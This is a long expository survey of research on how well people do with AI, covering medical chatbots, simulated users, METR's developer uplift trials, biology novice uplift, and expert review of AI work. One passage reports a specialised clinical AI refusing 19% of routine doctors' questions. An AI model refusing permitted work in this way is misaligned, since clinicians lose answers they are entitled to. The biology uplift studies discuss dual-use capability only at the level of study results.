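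Users also reached the right answer on some questions that a model almost always got wrong by itself. In 49% of these successful conversations with GPT-4o and 43% with Llama-3.1-8b, the model gave the right answer because of how the user asked. In other cases, the user recognised a mistake and corrected it. With Llama-3.1-8b, user-AI accuracy was higher than the model's own on 44% of questions and lower on 39%. With GPT-4o, it was higher on 15% and lower on 57%.

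The chatbots clearly helped overall. In the answer-first condition, people corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using the chatbot and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. This is compatible with the medical study because ChatBench compares people using a chatbot with people relying on their own knowledge, while the medical control group had access to the internet. A chatbot can improve on what people know unaided without improving on a search engine. Claims that AI helps people should therefore specify the alternative.

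### Replacing the users with a model

Experiments like these are slow and expensive, and a developer would have to repeat them for every new model. A simulated user is a language model that stands in for the person. Given a goal and some background, it writes the messages and determines when it has its answer. Developers can run thousands of these conversations overnight and test every system with the same simulated user.

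Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient. Using a prompt adapted from earlier medical research, they instructed it to act as someone without medical knowledge and to use everyday language. GPT-4o had ten conversations for each combination of scenario and model, 300 in all. The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the results for human participants.

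The simulated patients were also wrong about which scenarios were hard, so researchers could not correct their overly optimistic scores by subtracting a fixed amount. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another for the course of action, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated. The simulated patients' answers also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. The estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, and the researchers added this test after registering their plan for the human experiment. But nothing in the results suggests that these simulated patients could replace real participants.

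Chang and colleagues had more success by training the simulator on real conversations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on specific examples, to write a participant's next message or submit the answer the participant chose, even when it was wrong. They trained the simulator on conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and real user-AI accuracy on the test questions.

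| Method of prediction | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter-only | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Fine-tuning raised the correlation by 22 points for GPT-4o and 26 for Llama-3.1-8b. Before fine-tuning, however, the simulator predicted human results less well than the cheaper method of asking the model the question and letting it answer freely. After fine-tuning, its correlation was higher than that method's by 14 points for GPT-4o but only 4 for Llama-3.1-8b. The simulator also had an advantage, because Chang and colleagues trained it on conversations with the same two models they tested it on. Developers would most like to know whether it can predict how people would do with a new model, but the study did not test this.

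### Newer tests of simulated users

Widely used benchmarks already include simulated users. In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return a purchase, and an AI agent must handle the request by following company policy and updating a database. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so only the customer changed.

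The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulators made its work easier by giving complete information at the start and staying polite when things went wrong. Of the messages people wrote, 29.0% were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% of those from GPT-4o playing the customer. A real customer might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, leaving the agent to find out the rest.

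Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of behaviour, task success and user ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models were not consistently better at imitating people. Four models that other researchers had trained specifically to simulate people or play roles did no better than general-purpose models, so the gains from fine-tuning in ChatBench do not mean that it works everywhere. Telling one simulator how real customers behave made it more realistic in some respects but lowered its total score from 70.9 to 64.6.

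The human customers also disagreed with the benchmark's automatic scoring. They considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. The customers may be wrong, since someone can be satisfied without knowing that the agent entered the wrong flight. But some of the disagreement comes from the scoring rule, which cannot distinguish an agent that fails from one that correctly refuses a request the policy forbids.

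A simulator may also represent some users better than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the τ-bench shopping tasks. In the American sample, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Across levels of task difficulty, the simulated results were off by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A developer who tested only with simulated customers would have no sign that the agent served one group worse.

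Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated runs overestimated the agent's success with real people on some tasks and underestimated it on others. On tasks where the agent succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with 39.0% of American participants. On tasks where it failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of them. Some of the second difference is probably an artefact, because a task can fail five times by chance and would then look easier in any new test. The researchers also ran all 115 shopping tasks with four models simulating the customer and found that the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, a gap as large as many differences between competing agents.

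The problem also appears in work that is more open-ended than customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and reports a large gap in behaviour. As a first attempt to reduce the gap, it combines pairs of simulators that reproduce different parts of what people do. The likely cause is that the models were trained to be good assistants. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a growing number of studies find that such models write predictable, cooperative and well-structured messages when they simulate users.

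Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulators for quick, broad comparisons between agents. They suggest having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area to check whether the agents' ranking stays the same. This seems right for choosing between prototypes, but it would not be enough to support a claim about how many customers an agent can serve, because the success rate depends so heavily on who plays the customer.

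### How much the results say about people and models today

The medical researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and ChatBench used models from the same year. Developers have since replaced all of these models, some of them several times. The scores therefore describe 2024 systems and do not support the statement in Bean and colleagues' public summary of the medical study that "chatbots still make terrible doctors".

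Newer models might close much of the gap, but greater medical knowledge alone would not have done so in this experiment, because GPT-4o already named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when given all the details of the case. Models would have to ask better questions and give clearer advice, and an exam score is weak evidence that they can do either.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of either experiment with 2026 models. *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, a Lahore University of Management Sciences trial that began recruiting in July 2026, comes closest to testing the remedy. It compares a standard chatbot with one that must first ask questions, then list the possible conditions, their likelihood and a recommended course of action in a fixed format. Both versions use GPT-4o, so the results will reflect the design of the interface more than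 progress in models. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a much larger trial from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, compared AI assistance with internet search among 6,360 participants. It finished in July 2025, but its results appear to be unpublished.

Other researchers have tested newer models without recruiting users. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses four conversations written by doctors, in which the patient's first messages are incomplete and misspelled and the signs of danger appear only later. This method tests whether a model asks the right questions before it gives advice, but it cannot test whether a worried person would understand and follow that advice.

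Another objection to both experiments is that the participants did not have the problems they were asking about. Someone with a real headache has more reason to persist, and can answer questions about it that the scenario's author did not foresee. But the scenario puts the symptoms into words, which a real patient has to do alone and perhaps while frightened. Which effect is stronger is hard to say. Trials with real patients would help, and the first are under way, as *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) shows.

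Paid participants may also hurry. ChatBench offered a small bonus for each correct answer to discourage this, while the medical study paid everyone the same. Hurrying lowers the user-AI score but not the AI-alone score, so it could explain part of the gap between them. It is a less convincing explanation for the medical control group's better results, because that group was paid the same and had just as much reason to hurry.

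Results also depend on the kind of user. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% in the control group. Medical students know which symptoms are worth reporting and can judge the model's suggestions, the two steps at which the British participants had trouble. The British participants' failure is therefore no reason to expect professionals to fail in their own field.

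Both of the main experiments also depend on an answer key. *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026) is a little closer to design work. A person or a model gives instructions for reproducing an existing visual layout, and another model produces it. Teams with a person ended up further from the target layout than teams of only models, mainly because they got the proportions of individual elements wrong. People built up the layout step by step, while most models described all of it in their first message. But a designer who starts without a target may give instructions step by step because each draft helps them decide what they want, and distance from a target cannot measure that benefit.

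## Experiments in which people do long tasks with and without AI

Participants in the medical study and ChatBench asked a chatbot short questions that had right answers. Most paid work takes hours or weeks and has no set of right answers to check against. To find out what AI contributes to such work, researchers compare how fast, how often or how well people finish a job with and without AI.

### How an uplift experiment works

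Suppose twenty business owners each have ten letters to write next month, and researchers want to know how much time a writing assistant saves. They could give the assistant to ten owners, chosen at random, and compare the two groups. Or every owner could list their letters in advance, and the researchers could toss a coin for each letter to decide whether the owner may use the assistant. Randomising letters usually gives a more precise answer from the same number of people, because each owner works both with and without the assistant, so differences in writing speed between owners matter less. But it can't show how a month of constant help changes how someone works, since every owner still writes some letters alone.

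Researchers also have to choose what to measure. Time is easy to compare if the finished work is about equally good. For tasks that many people never finish, researchers often count completions, but this treats someone who fails at the last step the same as someone who never started. In open-ended work, quality matters most but is the hardest to measure, because experts have to judge the results, ideally without knowing who had help from AI.

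For time, the effect is a ratio:

effect = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

If letters take an average of 24 minutes with the assistant and 30 without it, the effect on time is 24/30 − 1, or −20%. A negative number means AI saves time. For completion, researchers usually divide the success rate with AI by the rate without it, so a ratio of 2 means people with AI succeed twice as often.

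If an owner is allowed to use the assistant for a letter but doesn't, the letter still counts in the AI group. If the researchers moved such letters to the group without AI, they would be comparing letters for which owners wanted help with letters for which they didn't, and would lose the benefit of randomising.

### Sixteen programmers

METR, a nonprofit research organisation that evaluates AI models, has run such experiments with programmers and changed their design as AI improved. For the first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

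Each developer listed repairs and improvements the project needed and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When developers could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each and reported their own working time, including time spent on any changes a colleague asked for in review.

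Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but judging by the developers' forecasts, the tasks in the AI condition happened to be slightly harder, so the researchers adjusted for this. As a rough illustration, suppose tasks average 130 minutes with AI and 100 without, but developers had expected the first set to take 10% longer regardless of AI. The fair comparison is then between 130 and 110 minutes, so AI adds about 18% instead of 30%.

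In METR's trial, developers defined their tasks before each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so using AI could not change what counted as a task. Studies of company data that count lines of code or finished contributions lack this protection. Developers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, so a study that counted lines would have reported a large gain. Some of the extra code may have been useful, which would mean the developers did more in the extra time they took, but the evidence was unclear.

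The researchers examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI and so perhaps used it where it didn't help. They also knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were large and complex, and much of the knowledge needed for a good repair was unwritten. Finally, the AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and some of their time writing prompts, waiting for replies and checking them.

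A trial at Google had the opposite result. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, had 96 of the company's engineers do the same complex task and estimated that AI reduced the time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. The Google engineers used tools from summer 2024, so better AI can't explain why they saved time while METR's developers lost it. The tasks are a more likely reason, since Google's researchers chose the task, whereas METR's developers brought work from projects they knew well.

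### Feeling faster

Before starting the tasks, developers in METR's trial forecast that AI would reduce the time they took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced their time by 20%. The measured effect was a 19% increase.

The developers could generally tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But estimating how much time AI saves is a different problem, because nobody does the same task fresh both with and without it. Effort may also mislead people. Some developers said that working with AI was less tiring, and easy work can feel shorter than hard work that takes less time.

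Outsiders' predictions were even less accurate. After the researchers described the trial to them, 34 economists predicted that AI would reduce the time by 39% on average, and 54 machine learning experts predicted an average reduction of 38%.

A company that asks its staff how much time AI saves could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong. Subtracting 39 percentage points from the answers wouldn't fix this, because that figure comes from 16 people using early-2025 tools and may be quite different elsewhere.

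### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the trial didn't produce the update METR had hoped for. By then, many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code.

The data cover more than 800 tasks. The estimated effect was −18% among the returning developers, with an interval from −38% to +9%, and −4% among the new ones, with an interval from −15% to +9%. Both intervals include zero. METR (2026) considers the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any improvement, so the change from +19% to −18% is not a reliable measure of progress in AI. METR does think developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026 than a year before.

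More developers refused to take part in the trial because they did not want to work without AI, which would have been forbidden for half of their tasks. When METR surveyed participants, 30% to 50% said they were withholding some tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. This is a selection effect, meaning that the tasks and people in the trial differ systematically from those left out.

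An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten tasks to do this month.

| Tasks | Number | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine repairs | 8 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Large changes that suit AI | 2 | 10 | 2 |

All ten tasks would take 36 hours without AI and 18.4 hours with it, an effect of −49%. But the developer dreads having to make a large change by hand and submits only the eight routine repairs. Those take 16 hours without AI and 14.4 with it, so the experiment gives an effect of −10%. That estimate is correct for routine repairs but far too small for the month's work as a whole. Recruiting more developers who behave in the same way would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

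The developer could also submit every task and then abandon a large change if the coin toss forbids AI. Suppose each condition receives four routine repairs and one large change. Finished tasks now average 1.84 hours with AI and 2 hours without it, an effect of −8%, because the second average omits the abandoned ten-hour task. Adjusting for forecasts would help only partly, since the trial would have no large change completed by hand for comparison. In the real trial, one developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI.

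METR thinks its estimates probably understate how much time AI saves. That seems right, but it assumes that the tasks developers withhold are the ones on which AI helps most. Developers can only go by how much they expect AI to help, and the first trial showed that their expectations can be very wrong. The selection may also have causes other than enthusiasm for AI. METR believes that cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50 contributed.

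Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Developers who ran several agents, or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the finished work differed in quality.

The new developers' small estimated gain is also puzzling, because some of their projects were smaller and younger, and the explanations for the first slowdown suggest that AI should help more on such projects. The difference between the two groups may be due to chance, since their intervals overlap widely, or the new developers may have withheld more of the tasks where AI would have helped most.

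METR considered giving each developer AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would take part, because they might have to do every task without AI. The comparison would also be less precise.

### More work or more valuable work

In the example, the developer may never have considered making the large changes before AI made them easy. Whether to include them depends on which question the experiment is meant to answer. A note on task substitution by METR (2026) uses a software engineer's working day to distinguish three measures of uplift.

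Before AI, the engineer spends eight hours a day writing four documents and four code changes, at an hour each. With AI, a code change takes half an hour, but a document still takes an hour. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, so they now finish four documents and eight code changes a day.

Uplift on old tasks compares the time for the original day's work. It took eight hours and now takes six, and 8/6 is an uplift of 33%. Uplift on new tasks uses the current day's work instead. This takes eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, an uplift of 50%. (These percentages describe how much more work fits into the same time, so an uplift of 33% corresponds to an effect of −25% in METR's trials.)

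The gain in value differs somewhat from both figures. If the day's value is the square root of the product of documents and changes, as METR supposes for illustration, it rises from 4 to about 5.66, or by 41%. This lies between the two figures because the engineer benefits from doing more of the work that now takes less time, but would not have spent the old amount of time on all of it.

The differences between the three measures grow as AI gets better. If AI reduces the time for a code change from five hours to one, the measures are 67%, 124% and 200%. An experiment could therefore show a threefold increase in speed on tasks people picked because AI does them well, when the gain in value was much smaller. The order of the measures depends on people knowing where AI helps and dividing their time accordingly, and METR's first trial gives reason to doubt that they do. Even so, the note explains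 why two careful experiments with the same model can disagree. METR (2026) has since asked AI users about speed and value separately in a survey.

### One task and two models

The simplest way to stop participants from choosing their tasks is to give everyone the same one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5.

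People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. METR published the result as a research note, a format for early work that has gone through less review than its papers.

This design solves the worst problems of the second trial. Nobody has to work without AI, so enthusiasts have little reason to stay away, and nobody can hold back a task. The outcome is also clear, because anyone can run the finished script and time it. In METR's earlier trials, developers with and without AI might have finished with different amounts of documentation and tests.

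But the pilot can't show how much faster people are with Fable 5 than with no AI at all. Fable 5 would make people 1.8 times as fast as they would be unaided if Opus 4.6 made no difference on this task, and about 3.6 times as fast if Opus 4.6 doubled their speed. Finding out would mean comparing Opus 4.6 with no AI, and it is again a problem to find people willing to work without AI. A LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, suggests comparing people who use AI now with old records of how long engineers took unaided. This would work only for tasks that are still relevant and that the models did not see in training.

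A result from a single task is also weak evidence about other work. Speeding up a script suits AI unusually well because an agent can try a change, time the result and try again without asking anyone what "better" means. There is no such measure for drafting the letter to the supplier. The 1.8 figure might be much too high for open-ended work, or too low for tasks that the older model could barely do.

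The figure also depends on how quickly progress slows down. Suppose people with the older model halve the script's running time in four hours, then spend four more getting it down to 48% of the original. If people with the newer model reach 48% after 4.4 hours, they are 1.8 times as fast, but a company that cares about the running time would hardly notice the difference between the two groups' scripts at that point. It is therefore useful to report both the time needed to reach the same result and how good the results are after the same amount of time.

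### Novices in biology

Two studies published in 2026 measured uplift in biology, where it matters for safety because AI might help untrained people do dangerous work. Both used models from around mid-2025 and compared novices who had language models and the internet with novices who had only the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave participants questions and programming tasks to do at a computer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had participants work in a physical laboratory.

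| | Computer-based study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Length | Up to 13 hours for a task | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Assignment | 10 people alternated between conditions; 47 had one condition each | Random, one condition per person |
| Main outcome | Accuracy of answers | Completing all three core tasks |
| Result with language models | 4.16 times more accurate | 5.2% succeeded |
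| Result without them | Baseline for comparison | 6.6% succeeded |

The gain of 4.16 in the computer-based study is large, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The figure may be a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), because a ratio of accuracies is hard to reconcile with the biggest improvement on any one set of questions, which was about fourfold. If so, someone who was right 30% of the time alone would be right about 64% of the time with AI, roughly double.

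Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that had expert scores. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this does not mean that the novices had become better biologists. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using AI. As in ChatBench, people did not get the models' full performance when using them.

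This study has weaker safeguards than the laboratory trial. Ten people gave most of the answers, alternating between conditions in a fixed order, and a few participants found some of the questions online. Some participants had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, which most novices lack. But these faults would have to be very serious to account for the whole difference.

In the laboratory, 4 of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from, and the researchers had registered this outcome measure in advance. The effect of AI remains uncertain. The interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

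The researchers had planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

Requiring success on all three tasks makes this problem worse. Suppose that novices have a 40% chance of completing each task, that AI raises it to 45%, and that success on one task doesn't affect the others. The chance of completing all three then rises from 6.4% to 9.1%, a relative increase of more than 40%. But in groups of this size, that means about seven successes instead of five, a difference too small for a statistical test to distinguish from chance.

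Partial progress is more informative here. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the group without AI on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. This is weaker evidence than 22 separate tests would give, because a person who reaches the fifth step of a task must have passed the first four. A statistical model that accounted for this sequence put the probability that AI helped people advance at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Another model, which pooled the tasks, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so its estimate is more a reason to run another trial than a firm result.

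### Why the computer and the laboratory disagree

Hong and colleagues offer two main explanations. Benchmark questions are written by experts, in technical language, and contain the facts that a model needs. A novice in a laboratory has to notice what has gone wrong, describe it and judge whether the answer makes sense. Zhang and colleagues' participants were also novices, but each started with a question that an expert had written. The medical study is consistent with this, since its models did much better with the full scenario than with what users told them.

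The other explanation is that the participants did not know how to use the models well. Despite four hours of training, 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, though a photograph could have shown a model what they could not describe. However, in the one task where the researchers could compare usage with success, people who used the models more were not clearly more successful. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because people who are stuck probably ask for more help, which could hide a benefit from using the models.

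Hands-on skill probably also matters. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any language model, which makes sense if watching someone handle equipment teaches more than reading a description. The models also made mistakes. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but were about equally likely to request the right ones.

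Unlike METR's developers, these participants grew less impressed with AI as they used it. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with language models came to think the models helped them less, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. A novice can't miss a failed experiment, but a programmer may not notice that a repair took 20 minutes too long.

Forecasters had expected far more from AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 77 people to predict the result, including virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' median forecasts, 30% and 40%, were furthest from the actual success rates. Yet they predicted the smallest proportional gain,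 about a third, which is close to the ratio of 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated for the core tasks in their pooled analysis. The virologists may have judged realistically how much a chatbot helps in a laboratory but underestimated how hard the work is for a beginner.

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, warns in a post for METR (2026) that such a trial may underestimate what AI can do in the real world. People take time to learn to use a new model, and outside developers may need months to build useful tools around it. Four new frontier models came out during the eight-week trial, and participants received new releases from the three companies in the study only late in that period. A novice starting today would have much stronger models and perhaps more practice with them, but would still have to do the laboratory work by hand.

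## Expert review and public preference votes

An experiment can show that people finish letters sooner with AI without showing that the letters are good, so someone has to read them. Evaluators can ask experts, who know the field but are scarce and expensive, or ask many ordinary users which of two answers they prefer.

### Code that passes its tests

Programming is well suited to comparing expert judgement with automatic scoring, because the same code can be assessed both ways. In a study METR published in March 2026, four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI-written code changes. The changes were attempts to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark OpenAI had stopped using a month earlier.

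The maintainers work on three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and their reviews covered 95 of its 500 problems. Five models had written the code, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers either accepted each change or asked for improvements and gave a reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the code, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style.

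Nearly all the AI-written changes had passed the benchmark's tests. METR counted changes that failed the tests as rejected, which would understate the models' performance if the tests often rejected good code. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes covering 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem. The check is rough because METR did not choose these changes at random.

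To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 changes that human programmers had written and the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they judged these changes to be 90% of the way to acceptable, so most of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches.

METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. This would be correct if maintainers accepted 68% of good changes and no bad ones, because they would then accept 34% of all changes when half were good. The adjustment is too generous if maintainers also accept some bad changes. If they accepted 10% of the bad changes, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that only about 41% of the model's changes were good.

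The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. The true acceptance rate for human code could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted score in this example between 42% and 62%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

After the adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers averaged 24.2 percentage points below their scores from the automatic tests, compared with 34.9 points before it. Both gaps are much too large to be due to chance. The unadjusted figure is more useful to a project that wants to know how much AI-written code it could accept unchanged. The adjusted figure is a fairer measure of how far the tests overrate the models, because the maintainers also rejected human-written code.

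Some of the rejected code had passed the tests but did not solve the problem or broke another part of the project. Other code worked but was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. A pass rate does not show these differences. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable changes hardly rose, but many more of the failures involved only code quality.

METR also converted the results into a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, on which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both numbers are rough, but forecasts of AI progress that use time horizons need to account for who did the grading.

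Better instructions might fix many of the quality problems, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The comparison with people was also unequal, because the models had one attempt, while human programmers normally revise their work after a review. METR still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models.

It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from the tests. When METR included only models that were the best of their time, the difference was 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error. The study also used a single scaffold and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

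METR's *Research Update* on algorithmic and holistic evaluation, a smaller study from 2025, found worse results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes, including four that had passed all the tests, and found none that a project could merge as it stood. They estimated that those four needed another 26 minutes of human work on average. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours per task, so using the model's code could still save time.

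All four changes lacked adequate tests of their own, a fault that METR told the maintainers to ignore in the later study. The tasks were also much bigger, with human solutions changing over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. These differences probably explain much of why none of the four changes was acceptable, while roughly half of those that passed the tests in 2026 were.

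### Two groups of doctors

Doctors have reached opposite conclusions about OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians that draws on medical literature. In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health published a comparison in the journal Nature Medicine in which general-purpose models beat it. Twelve doctors rated answers to 100 questions from everyday practice, according to Dennstädt's *Medicine*, an article for the technology site heise online. Soon afterwards, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that OpenEvidence beat general-purpose models in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*.

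| | NYU study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 that doctors had put to a GPT-based assistant at NYU | 620 that doctors had put to OpenEvidence |
| Raters | 12 doctors | 149 doctors, each working within their specialty |
| Type of judgement | Each answer by itself, on a scale from 1 to 4 | Two answers side by side |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
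| Result | General models 3.52 to 3.62, OpenEvidence 3.24 | OpenEvidence ahead on all five criteria |

In the NYU study, three doctors marked each answer for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had produced it. The systems did not differ significantly in safety, but the doctors often wrote that OpenEvidence's answers left out clinical content, including some that could affect safety. UpToDate Expert AI, another specialised system, scored 3.17 and refused to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models.

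Feng and colleagues calculated each system's win difference by subtracting its losses from its wins and dividing by the number of comparisons. If doctors prefer a system's answer in 45 of 100 comparisons, prefer the other answer in 20 and rate the rest equal, its win difference is +25 points. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored about +25, GPT-5.5 scored −21 and the other two models scored close to zero.

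Doctors may ask different tools different questions, which could explain part of the contradiction. But both studies also used questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark, and their results still disagreed. In the NYU study, AI models graded the answers, and GPT-5.2 scored 88.0 out of 100 while OpenEvidence scored 62.6. In the other study, doctors compared answers to HealthBench questions and favoured OpenEvidence, with a win difference of 14 points for accuracy. Some of the systems had changed between the studies, but who graded the answers and how they did it probably matter a lot.

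Answer length also mattered. Every system had a positive win difference for accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two. GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons, which may partly explain why it came last. Longer answers may also contain more correct information, so the preference for them is not necessarily a bias.

Each study has attracted questions about its independence. OpenEvidence ran the survey for Feng and colleagues and paid the doctors. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it contacted completed the survey. The researchers do not work for the company, and they planned the analysis in advance and released the data. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence accused the NYU team of hiding a conflict of interest, because the team had asked for access to OpenEvidence's software for an in-house product. Oermann replied that the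 authors had disclosed their interests as the rules require.

### Seven hours of work, compared blind

OpenAI has applied expert comparison to a much wider range of work. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, journalism and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by a model and a human expert.

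In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Experts judged its work as good as or better than the human's 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These figures count ties as successes, so equal performance gives a score above 50% whenever there are ties. For example, two equally good professionals would each score 60% if graders called 20% of the comparisons a tie. Ties are unlikely to explain a score of 84.9%, so by this measure the best models now do better than the experts on tasks of this kind.

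The tasks leave out much of what makes professional work difficult. The prompt supplies all the context, the model has one attempt, and nobody has to talk to a client or colleague. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

Experts most often rejected work by Claude, Gemini and Grok because it did not follow the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its layout, among other things, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain text but 48% on PowerPoint presentations. The tasks also differ between formats, so appearance may not explain the whole gap.

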